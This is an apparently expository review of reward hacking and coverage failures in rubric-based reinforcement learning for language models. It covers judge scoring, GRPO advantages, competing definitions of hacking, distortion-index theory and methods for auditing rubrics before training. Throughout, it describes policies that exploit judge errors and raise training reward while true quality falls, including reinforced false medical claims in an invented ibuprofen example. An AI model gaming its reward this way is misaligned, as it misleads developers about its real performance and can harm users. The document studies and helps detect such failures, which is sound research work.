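# Measuring reward hacking and coverage failures in open-ended language-model reinforcement learning

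## How reinforcement learning scores open-ended answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a separate grader scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and the score it is optimised for the training reward. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, to make it more accurate, helpful or safe.

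In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that compares a final answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Many requests to language models can't be checked this way. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, describe open-ended tasks as those where many different outputs can be valid and where an output may satisfy one part of a request while failing another. Advice to a patient, for instance, can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but too long to be useful. The request also often doesn't state what counts as a good answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly describes these as tasks where correctness is not binary, and adds that their reward depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

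This dependence allows reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving on what the reward was meant to measure. It also means that a reward can omit something that matters, or stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones. All three problems arise from how graders produce the reward and how the training algorithm uses it.

### Where the reward comes from

The oldest of the common sources is a reward model trained on human preferences. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a separate model, r, so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

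$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

People should prefer each of two equally scored answers half the time, and should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The policy then trains on the score, r. A reward model returns only this number, without reasons. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such models also tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

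A second source of reward is an existing language model, the judge, which needs no comparisons. Developers prompt it to grade each answer as a whole, say from 1 to 10, and rescale the grade to lie between 0 and 1. This is easy to set up, but the standard for a 7 is left to the model. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward built on a model's judgments also has that model's blind spots.

The third source gives the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics turn an examiner's tacit sense of quality into explicit standards. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides only whether an answer does something, not how well. Some criteria hardly need a judge because a program can verify them by extracting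 a piece of content from the answer and matching it against a known target. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates these from "fuzzy" criteria, which require an understanding of language.

Some evidence suggests that the added structure helps. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested the results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Training on a bare 1-to-10 grade led to a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and to 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote based on reference answers. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer led to 32.0%, so part of the advantage came from the reference answers. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which favours a policy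 trained on rubrics, but the team also found relative gains of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that isn't graded by rubric.

In the best of these variants, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single overall grade. Alternatively, the judge can grade each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the results using fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues found that this form was somewhat weaker and its weights were hard to tune, but that it was easier to interpret. It also leaves a record of which criterion earned which credit, which is very useful for measuring what goes wrong in training.

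### The rubric reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria. With yes-or-no grades, and divided by the total weight so that a perfect answer earns 1, it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise.

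Take an invented example. A patient on blood-pressure tablets asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen. The rubric has four criteria:

- A: names the risk of raised blood pressure (weight 3)
- B: names an alternative (weight 2)
- C: advises asking a pharmacist or doctor (weight 2)
- D: states the maximum dose (weight 1)

The weights add up to 8. An answer that meets A and C earns (3 + 2) / 8 = 0.625.

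Rubrics can also list faults, which complicates the formula. Suppose for a moment that the rubric had a fifth criterion, E, "makes a false claim about the medicine", with weight −2. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an answer credit for every fault it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

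Here g_k = 1 means that the description holds, whether it describes a strength or a fault. The judge must therefore mark "no" on E when the answer is sound, and the team's grading prompt gives two worked examples of this. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the reversal by wording such criteria positively ("avoids misinformation"), which does not change the arithmetic.

Under this rule an answer that offers nothing still earns something for having no faults. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, remove that floor with an offset:

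$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k - B}{P}$$

All weights are now positive, m_k is 1 when the answer does as it should (which for a fault means avoiding it), B is the combined weight of the faults, and P is the combined weight of everything else. A third treatment is harsher. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that work with images, a confirmed fault cancels all the credit an answer has earned. Applied to the ibuprofen rubric with E added, the three rules give these rewards:

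| Answer | Credit for avoided faults (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Offset (Fan and Yoon) | Veto (*V-Rubrics*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A and C, nothing false | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Meets A to D, with a false claim | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nothing useful, nothing false | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

For any one prompt, the first two rules differ only by a shift and a change of scale, so they always rank answers the same way. Both rank the full answer with a false claim above the shorter answer without one, because B and D together add 3 points and the false claim subtracts 2. A rubric can therefore include a penalty for a fault and still give a higher score to an answer that has it.

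### One training step

The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Eight of the nineteen methods that Shan and Shao tabulate train with it, more than with any other algorithm. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with one another, so the developer does not need a separate model to predict the expected reward.

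A step begins with sampling. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, a rollout group. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt and *DeepSeekMath* 64; four are enough for the example. The judge grades each answer, and the formula turns the grades into rewards. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, its distance from the group's mean reward in units of the group's standard deviation:

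$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards, and σ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. With the original four criteria, the ibuprofen group has a mean of 0.6875 and a standard deviation of about 0.286.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.625 | −0.0625 | −0.22 |
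| 2 | A, B, C | 0.875 | 0.1875 | 0.65 |
| 3 | C | 0.25 | −0.4375 | −1.53 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 0.3125 | 1.09 |

Answer 1 is reasonable and earns well over half the available credit, but its advantage is negative because the rest of its group scored higher on average. The same text would have had a positive advantage in a weaker group. Training depends on reward differences within the group, regardless of the overall reward level.

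Finally the algorithm updates the policy. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average, over all tokens and answers, of

$$\min\big(\rho\,A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

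minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. For answer 4 the expression grows as its tokens become more probable, until ρ reaches 1 + ε and there is nothing more to gain. For answer 3 it grows as the tokens become less probable, down to 1 − ε. The limits keep a single step from changing the policy too much on the strength of a few samples.

Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when that advantage is positive, it reinforces the answer's bad sentences along with the good ones. Jin and colleagues regard this as a weakness for long outputs, because the reward does not indicate which passage earned it. They use the judge's diagnosis of what failed to weight parts of an answer differently.

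Some variants of the algorithm change how σ is used, along with other details. Bay and Yearick (2026) compare how two of them treat σ in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so its advantage would be the fourth column of the table, and DAPO discards groups in which σ is zero.

### How the reward fails while the curve rises

Each of the three failures can be placed in the ibuprofen group.

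Suppose answer 1 says "there are other options for pain", and the judge wrongly credits this vague hint as naming an alternative. The answer's reward rises to 0.875, the group's mean rises to 0.75, and the answer's advantage goes from −0.22 to about +0.43. Training now reinforces an answer it would have discouraged. The advantage of answer 2, which does name an alternative, drops from 0.65 to the same 0.43. Such errors become judge exploitation once the policy starts to benefit from them. Fan and Yoon observed similar sign changes when they replayed recorded rollout groups and removed credit for content missing from the answers.

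Suppose instead that answer 4 also falsely tells the patient that taking ibuprofen with food cancels its effect on blood pressure. This is a coverage failure, because none of the four criteria penalises the false claim. The reward stays at 1.0 and the advantage at 1.09, so training makes the claim more probable along with the rest of the answer.

Or suppose that after more training all four answers meet all four criteria. Every reward is then 1.0, equal to the group's mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update, even if one answer is clear and another rambles.

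Developers commonly follow a run by plotting the average training reward against the number of steps, but none of these failures necessarily lowers that curve. If answer 1 really learned to name an alternative, the group's mean would rise from 0.6875 to 0.75, and the wrong credit produces the same rise. The false claim leaves the mean unchanged. When every answer meets every criterion, the mean reaches its maximum, whether or not the policy has mastered the subject. The curve measures the credit the judge gives for the rubric's criteria, and the policy is trained to collect that credit by any route that works, so successful optimisation raises the curve whether or not the run is healthy.

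Mahmoud and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), with all other training settings the same. In all four runs, the training reward peaked at the last saved checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. Three stronger judges that were not used in training graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Their scores peaked near the end of training in the runs with the stronger training judge, but midway through in the runs with the weak one. The team ran each configuration only once, so this difference could be due to chance, but Fan and Yoon report a similar divergence with another policy, Qwen3-8B, and two training judges. Their training reward rose while the scores from a stronger panel fell. That panel credited a criterion only when all three members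 agreed. This strict rule would lower its scores throughout training but would not by itself explain the decline.

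## What counts as reward hacking, a coverage failure and an informative reward

In the runs with the weak judge, the outside scores rose before they fell, and the published definitions of reward hacking differ on whether such a run counts as reward hacking. All of them involve a gap between the training reward and the true quality of the answers, which is how good the answers are by the developers' intended standard (most papers call this the true reward). But the definitions compare different policies, so each requires different measurements.

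### Definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, locate the problem in the rewards themselves, before any training. Write J_R(π) for the average training reward of a policy π, and J_Q(π) for the average true quality of its answers. The two scales form a hackable pair if, among the policies under consideration, there are two for which

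$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_Q(\pi) > J_Q(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ would then raise the reward and lower the quality. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic earns more reward than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner gets less value. The reward is therefore hackable with respect to the owner's values. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while giving the owner less value, even though the reward omits the kitchen.

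This holds only while the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. If it can choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days, and does nothing else, earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 and is worth 1.

Language models sample their answers, so their policies are stochastic. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of scales is unhackable only if one scale gives every policy the same average score or both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.) The argument is short when policies can be mixed freely. If two scales never conflict and neither is constant, some policy scores highest on both and another scores lowest on both. We can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin before each answer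 to decide which one writes it. As the probability of choosing the better policy rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises from lowest to highest on both scales. Any third policy therefore matches the mixture's training reward at some weight and its true quality at some weight. If those weights differed, a mixture with a weight between them would beat the third policy on one scale and lose to it on the other, which is a conflict. The two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, so both scales rank all policies identically.

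Restricting attention to policies that earn nearly the maximum reward does not help, because the theorem covers them too. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some reward ranks them differently from true quality without putting any two in the opposite order. The saved checkpoints of a run are a finite set, so a developer can search them for two that the training reward and a reference score put in opposite orders, ignoring differences below some margin. This search can't rule out conflicts among policies the run has not reached. A hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies on which the reward and true quality conflict.

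Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this standard too strict to be useful, since almost no practical reward can meet it. They anchor their definition to the starting policy, π₀. A reward qualifies as a proxy for quality only if the two correlate positively over the behaviour of π₀. This excludes cases like a reward equal to minus the true quality, which would make quality fall but was never a plausible stand-in for it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, ends up below the starting policy:

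$$J_Q(\pi) < J_Q(\pi_0)$$

In a traffic simulation, the reward is average vehicle speed and the true goal is short commutes, which are correlated under ordinary human driving. Optimising the reward produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the true score fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. In a test with language models, a large reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one supplied the training reward. The true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when training did not limit how far the policy could drift. The researchers did not train a policy on the large model for comparison because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

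The third definition follows a run through time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$R = Q + B + \epsilon$$

where Q is true quality, B is the credit that comes from the judge's biases, and ε is noise. Hacking occurs while the average of B is rising and the average of Q is flat or falling. Neither is directly observable in an ordinary run, so the team studies runs in which it has added a known bias to the reward.

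### One run, different verdicts

In an invented run with three checkpoints, true quality goes from 50 to 60 to 55. The training reward, put on the same scale, goes from 50 to 65 to 80, so the bias term goes from 0 to 5 to 25. Reward and quality correlate positively at the start of this run.

| Definition | What one must measure | Verdict | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Reward and quality for pairs of policies | Hackable: the last checkpoint has more reward and less quality than the middle one | Whether the reward is safe to optimise without limit |
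| Laidlaw and colleagues | Their correlation at the start; quality at the start and the end | No hacking: 55 is above 50 | Whether to replace the starting policy with the trained one |
| Wang and colleagues | The trends in quality and bias | Hacking after the middle checkpoint | When to stop, and which checkpoint to keep |

These verdicts are compatible, since the last checkpoint is better than the starting policy and the middle one is better than both. It is a mistake, though, to use one verdict for a decision that depends on another, for example by citing the gain from 50 to 55 as evidence that the second half of training did no harm. The verdict on the second half also depends on the drop from 60 to 55 being larger than the measurement error. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so some decline after an apparent peak is likely even if the policy did not get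 worse.

A stricter standard compares a policy with the best quality any policy could reach. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified if the policy that maximises it falls short of that optimum. A run with quality scores of 50, 60 and 60 could fail this test even though its quality never declined. This comparison is the right one for deciding whether a better reward is worth developing, but it is also the hardest to make, because nobody knows the optimum for open-ended answers.

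All of these definitions compare averages. An average can rise by 5 points while false claims become more frequent, if enough else improves. The definitions also don't identify what went wrong. In a literal reading of R = Q + B + ε, B is the difference between reward and quality. If a judge applies the four ibuprofen criteria without error while the policy begins to add false claims, quality falls but the reward does not, so B must rise. The run then meets the dynamic definition although the judge made no mistake, and a better judge would not help. Distinguishing such cases from judge errors requires a separate definition of what the reward leaves out.

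### What counts as a coverage failure

A coverage failure is a relevant behaviour that no part of the reward scores. In principle, we can test for one by changing only that behaviour in an answer, by enough to make the answer better or worse, and grading both versions exactly as the rubric prescribes. If no such change ever affects the reward, the reward does not cover the behaviour. By this test, the original ibuprofen rubric does not cover false claims.

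Other faults can look like coverage failures in the finished policy but need different repairs. If the rubric asks for an alternative to ibuprofen and the judge gives credit for a vague hint, the rubric covers alternatives but the judge has misapplied it. Fixing this requires a better judge or clearer wording. If the rubric subtracts 2 points for a false claim but an answer containing the claim still wins on other criteria, the rubric covers the behaviour but gives it too little weight.

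A criterion that rewards advising the user to ask a pharmacist is saturated when every answer in the group gives that advice. It no longer separates the answers, but an answer that dropped the advice would still lose reward, so deleting the criterion would create a coverage failure. If the rubric penalises ignoring a pregnancy but no training prompt mentions one, the gap is in the prompts. Rewording the rubric will not help unless some training prompts mention pregnancy.

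If the judge gives one overall grade without a rubric, developers have no written list of criteria to inspect. They have to find out what the grade covers by changing answers and seeing how the grade changes.

The word "coverage" also has another meaning in this field. The benchmark ResearcherBench has a "coverage score", which *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, the same formula as the rubric reward. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades medical answers against 30 criteria per case and reports a "Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score". An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria earns nothing, and credit then grows in equal steps up to 30. The threshold is 10 because answers written by physicians met about that many criteria on average.

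Both scores measure how much of the rubric an answer satisfies, but not how well the rubric covers what matters. A policy could therefore reach 100% on either score while getting worse in ways that no criterion mentions. Zheng and colleagues caution that their criteria do not replace a complete safety audit, and they leave explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Why omitted qualities can get worse

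Leaving a behaviour out of the reward allows it to change but doesn't explain why it would get worse. To explain that, theorists assume that scored and unscored qualities compete for some limited resource.

The idea comes from the economics of employment. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Tying pay more closely to the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores has a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect what it leaves out. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. In reinforcement learning, the nearest counterpart of a fixed wage is weaker optimisation, through fewer training steps or a larger penalty for drifting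 from the starting policy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply similar reasoning to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). As Skalse and colleagues summarise the result, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can drive true quality arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further unit of a feature adds less value than the one before (decreasing marginal utility) and requires giving up more of the other features (increasing opportunity cost).

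As a toy example, suppose 10 units of effort on an answer are split between a scored property, s, and an unscored one, u. The answer's true quality is ln s + ln u, but its reward is s.

| Scored effort, s | Unscored effort, u | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The reward rises from row to row, while true quality rises, peaks and then collapses. So omission alone can produce the shape of the 50–60–55 run, even when the judge makes no errors. True quality falls without limit here because the logarithm has no lower limit. With square roots instead, true quality would start at 4.00, peak at 4.47 and never fall below 3.16. How bad the outcome gets depends on whether an answer can do without the unscored quality.

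### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the multi-task model to make a separate prediction for each dimension of quality. They assume that quality has N dimensions, that the evaluation covers only K of them, that training affects behaviour, and that the policy has limited effort to spend. Effort e_i spent on dimension i produces quality g(e_i), with diminishing returns. The true value of the answer is the sum of w_i g(e_i), where w_i is the importance of dimension i.

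The trained policy behaves as if it maximised the same sum with different weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the reward scores dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here r_i is the weight of dimension i in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives behaviour in place of the developer's real aims. The distortion index is the ratio of the policy's weight to the true one:

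$$D_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{w_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda\, r_i / w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{scored} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{unscored} \end{cases}$$

To see what the index predicts, compare the policy's division of effort with the ideal one. In any optimal division, the last unit of effort must bring the same return in every dimension, or moving some of it would help. So w_i g′(e_i) equals a constant, μ_ideal, in the ideal division, and w̃_i g′(e_i) equals another constant, μ_policy, in the policy's. Dividing one condition by the other gives

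$$\frac{g'(e_i^{\text{policy}})}{g'(e_i^{\text{ideal}})} = \frac{\mu_{\text{policy}} / \mu_{\text{ideal}}}{D_i}$$

Because returns diminish, a higher g′ means less effort. The policy therefore puts less effort than the ideal into dimension i whenever D_i is below μ_policy/μ_ideal. Both divisions use the same total effort, so the policy cannot exceed the ideal on every dimension, and the dimensions with the lowest index, which are the unscored ones, must get less than the ideal.

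Suppose three qualities matter equally (each w_i is 1), λ is 0.5, and g is the square root. Effort is then proportional to the square of the policy's weight.

| Quality | Reward weight, r | Distortion index, D | Ideal share of effort | Policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored heavily | 3 | 2.0 | 33% | 70% |
| Scored moderately | 1.4 | 1.2 | 33% | 25% |
| Unscored | none | 0.5 | 33% | 4% |

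The middle row contradicts one of the paper's corollaries. Wang and Huang state that a scored dimension receives too much effort whenever its index exceeds 1. Here the index is 1.2, but the dimension still loses effort because so much of the budget goes to the heavily scored dimension. The correct threshold is μ_policy/μ_ideal, which is about 1.38 in this example. The order of the indices is still useful for deciding which dimensions to inspect first, and Wang and Huang propose computing it before deployment.

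### Is hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their theorem supports a weaker claim, because it measures the loss against the ideal division of effort rather than against the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy has 3 units of effort and divides them equally among the three qualities, for a true value of 3. Training makes it more capable, raising its budget to 30 units, but also distorts the division as in the table. The unscored quality now receives 1.3 units, more than it had before, and the true value is 8.5, compared with 9.5 under an ideal division of the 30 units. The theorem guarantees only that there is some shortfall of this kind. This example is not hacking by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues.

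The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that the reward omits some dimensions of quality. The equation for w̃_i gives unscored dimensions no weight in the reward, and this causes the distortion more than the limited size of the evaluation does. A judge who reads the whole answer might be able to respond to everything in it with a single grade. Wang and Huang reject this because a single number supplies only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge. But a rubric reward is also a single number once the formula has added up the criteria. In their own equations, the policy's division of effort depends on which qualities change that number and by how much. It would be ideal if every quality changed the number in proportion to its true importance. Real judges probably can't achieve this exactly, but that is an empirical claim that the axioms do not establish.

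Their argument about models that use tools has the same weakness. They estimate that a model with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to evaluate, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact in a way that matters. If α is 0.5, 10 tools bring at least 32 qualities and 100 tools at least 2,575. A team that can evaluate five qualities per tool would cover all of that minimum with 10 tools, but only about a fifth of it with 100. The number of possible interactions does grow this quickly, but counting them gives a trivial interaction the same weight as a dangerous one, and one check on the final result may respond to many interactions at once.

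Finally, the qualities have to compete, as they often do under a strict length limit, where a sentence about alternatives takes the place of one about risks. In other cases they support each other. Wang and Huang concede that reasoning which makes an answer more accurate can also make it more coherent, so effort spent on a scored quality can improve an unscored one. They maintain that some neglect persists as long as the correlation is imperfect, but their proof does not cover that case. Gunjal and colleagues also found gains on GPQA-Diamond, which show that abilities outside the reward can improve.

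So a trained policy will almost inevitably fall short of an ideal, but it need not become worse than the starting policy. Theory can suggest which behaviours are at risk, but developers have to measure whether a particular one got better or worse.

### Informativeness under the current policy

A reward can also fail without pushing the policy in a bad direction, by no longer telling its better answers from its worse ones. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy is a natural starting point for a definition, with two changes. The first is to use the current policy, π_t, instead of the starting one. The second is to compute the correlation separately for each prompt, x:

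$$I_t(x) = \operatorname{Corr}_{\,y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big(R(x,y),\; Q(x,y)\big)$$

The informativeness of the reward at step t is the average of I_t(x) over the training prompts. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the correlation is undefined and the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO, so it makes sense to set I_t(x) to 0 for that prompt.

The correlation between reward and quality should be computed separately for each prompt because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a hard question have true qualities of 30 and 40 and earn rewards of 0.4 and 0.3, while two answers to an easy question have qualities of 80 and 90 and earn 0.9 and 0.8. Across all four answers, reward and quality correlate at 0.92, but within each question the correlation is −1, so training would reinforce the worse answer both times. The overall correlation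 is high only because answers to the easy question have both higher quality and higher rewards.

The current policy matters because the starting correlation soon stops guaranteeing anything. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in quality:

$$\frac{J_Q(\pi) - J_Q(\pi_0)}{\sigma_Q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

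Here r is the correlation under the starting policy, and σ_Q and σ_R are the standard deviations of quality and reward under it. The drift, χ², is the average factor by which the new policy's answers have become more probable, minus 1. If r is 0.6 and the training reward has risen by 2 standard deviations, the formula guarantees an improvement only while χ² is below 6.25, which means the answers are on average less than 7.25 times as probable as before. A 200-token answer passes that point when each token becomes 1% more probable, since 1.01²⁰⁰ is about 7.3. Quality may well keep improving beyond that point, but only new measurements on the current policy's answers can show this.

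A reward's informativeness can therefore change while the rubric, the judge and the prompts stay the same. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes benchmark saturation as a reduced ability to separate the systems being compared, which can set in below the maximum score. A reward compares the policy's own answers, so a criterion that every answer fails is as uninformative as one that every answer meets. A criterion that every answer fails at first can become informative once some answers meet it.

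A reward must vary to be informative, but variation is not enough, because a judge that graded at random would also produce varied rewards. A coverage failure can still occur when the reward is highly informative. If all of the current answers contain the false claim about food, or none of them do, the claim does not explain any difference in quality between them, so the correlation can be perfect even though the rubric omits the claim.

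## Checking what a reward leaves out before training

A developer can search for coverage failures before training, because the search needs only the prompts, the rubric, a judge and some sample answers. The developer first compares the rubric with the prompt and then, where possible, with an expert's rubric. Next, the developer grades answers written to expose the rubric's gaps. Finally, the developer checks whether a stronger model meets each criterion more often than a weaker one.

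### Step 1: compare the rubric with the prompt

A natural first check is whether the reward covers what the user explicitly asked for. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for writing and repairing rubrics automatically, has a language model split the prompt into atomic requirements, each containing one obligation. The model looks for explicit requests, prohibitions, and instructions about format, audience or visible reasoning, and must support each requirement with a short quotation from the prompt. A second call marks each requirement as covered, partly covered or uncovered. A requirement counts as covered only if an answer that violated it would fail a specific criterion, so a generic criterion like "the answer is well organised" doesn't count as covering any requirement.

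In the ibuprofen example, the patient's question contains two requirements, and the rubric's four criteria (A: risk of raised blood pressure, B: alternative, C: pharmacist or doctor, D: maximum dose) leave a gap in both:

| Requirement in the prompt | Verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether it is all right to take ibuprofen | Uncovered | An answer can meet A to D without ever saying yes or no |
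| Take the patient's tablets into account | Partly covered by A | An answer can name the risk without mentioning that ibuprofen can weaken the tablets' effect |

So the rubric doesn't check the one thing the patient asked. But this step does not find the missing penalty for false claims, because patients don't explicitly ask for true answers. Tkachenko and colleagues exclude such unstated expectations from this step to keep the model from inventing requirements. In their tests, the step added fewer than one criterion per rubric on average and did not bring the rubrics' scores closer to those of expert rubrics.

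Unstated requirements are harder to count. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for them in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' conversations with models. In 89.1% of the 525 conversations, a majority of the five models flagged the physicians' rubric for omitting a checkable requirement implied by the prompt. These rubrics average only about two criteria each, so some omission is unsurprising. The exact rate also deserves little trust, because no people checked the models' judgments and the models agreed poorly about which rubrics or criteria had a given fault (Cohen's kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed well when grading answers (0.74 to 0.88). A developer can still use the individual reported omissions as candidates to check.

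### Step 2: compute recall against an expert rubric

If an expert has written a rubric for the same prompt, the developer can measure how much of it the rubric under audit contains. Let R* be the set of expert criteria and C the set of criteria under audit:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{number of criteria in } R^* \text{ that some criterion in } C \text{ matches}}{\text{number of criteria in } R^*}$$

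The result depends on what counts as a match. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) requires the rubric to cover an expert criterion fully, so "mentions side effects" would not match "names the risk of raised blood pressure". *RubricRAG* (2026) counts criteria with no counterpart in the expert rubric as hallucinations, whereas *From Structure to Validity* credits them as novel if they are valid and relevant. The second rule suits an audit better because the expert may have forgotten something.

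Recall gives every expert criterion the same weight. If an expert's rubric consisted of A to D plus a penalty for false claims, the ibuprofen rubric would have a recall of 0.8 despite lacking the penalty, which protects the patient from misinformation. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) therefore reports coverage and also compares the scores that the generated and expert rubrics give the same answers, measuring how similarly the rubrics rank the answers and how far apart the scores are on average. For GRPO, the ranking matters more because only reward differences within a group affect training.

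Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, used recall to find where automatically written rubrics lose coverage. Their tasks came from due diligence, in which lawyers and analysts check the documents behind a business deal. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. Several generation processes searched the documents in different ways and together produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. These candidates matched 87.6% of the expert criteria, averaged over the four tasks.

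Few people would grade with 400 criteria, so the method ranks the candidates without consulting the expert rubric. The top 60 matched only 0.349 of the expert criteria. The team ran a greedy diagnostic to test whether a different 60 from the same pool could have matched more. Starting from an empty rubric, it repeatedly adds the candidate that matches the most expert criteria not yet matched. Suppose candidates 1 and 2 both match expert criteria a and b, while candidate 3 matches c. The greedy procedure picks 1 and then 3, which cover all three criteria, whereas a ranking that puts 1 and 2 first covers only a and b with two picks. The procedure needs the expert rubric, so it can't build a rubric where none exists, but it shows how many expert criteria a better selection could have matched.

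| Criteria kept | Recall, ranked without the expert rubric | Recall, greedy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 | 0.368 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.573 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 | 0.527 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 0.154 |

At 60 criteria, generation missed 12.4% of the expert criteria and selection lost another 52.7%, so asking the model for more criteria would not have recovered most of the missing ones.

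This gap is partly due to the ranking method, which scores each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. When the model has written the same requirement in many different wordings, those versions all rank near the top, and the near-duplicates add little coverage. A ranking that penalised overlap might do much better. Some gap would probably remain, because experts choose among valid criteria partly by judgment, and no method could fully predict their choices.

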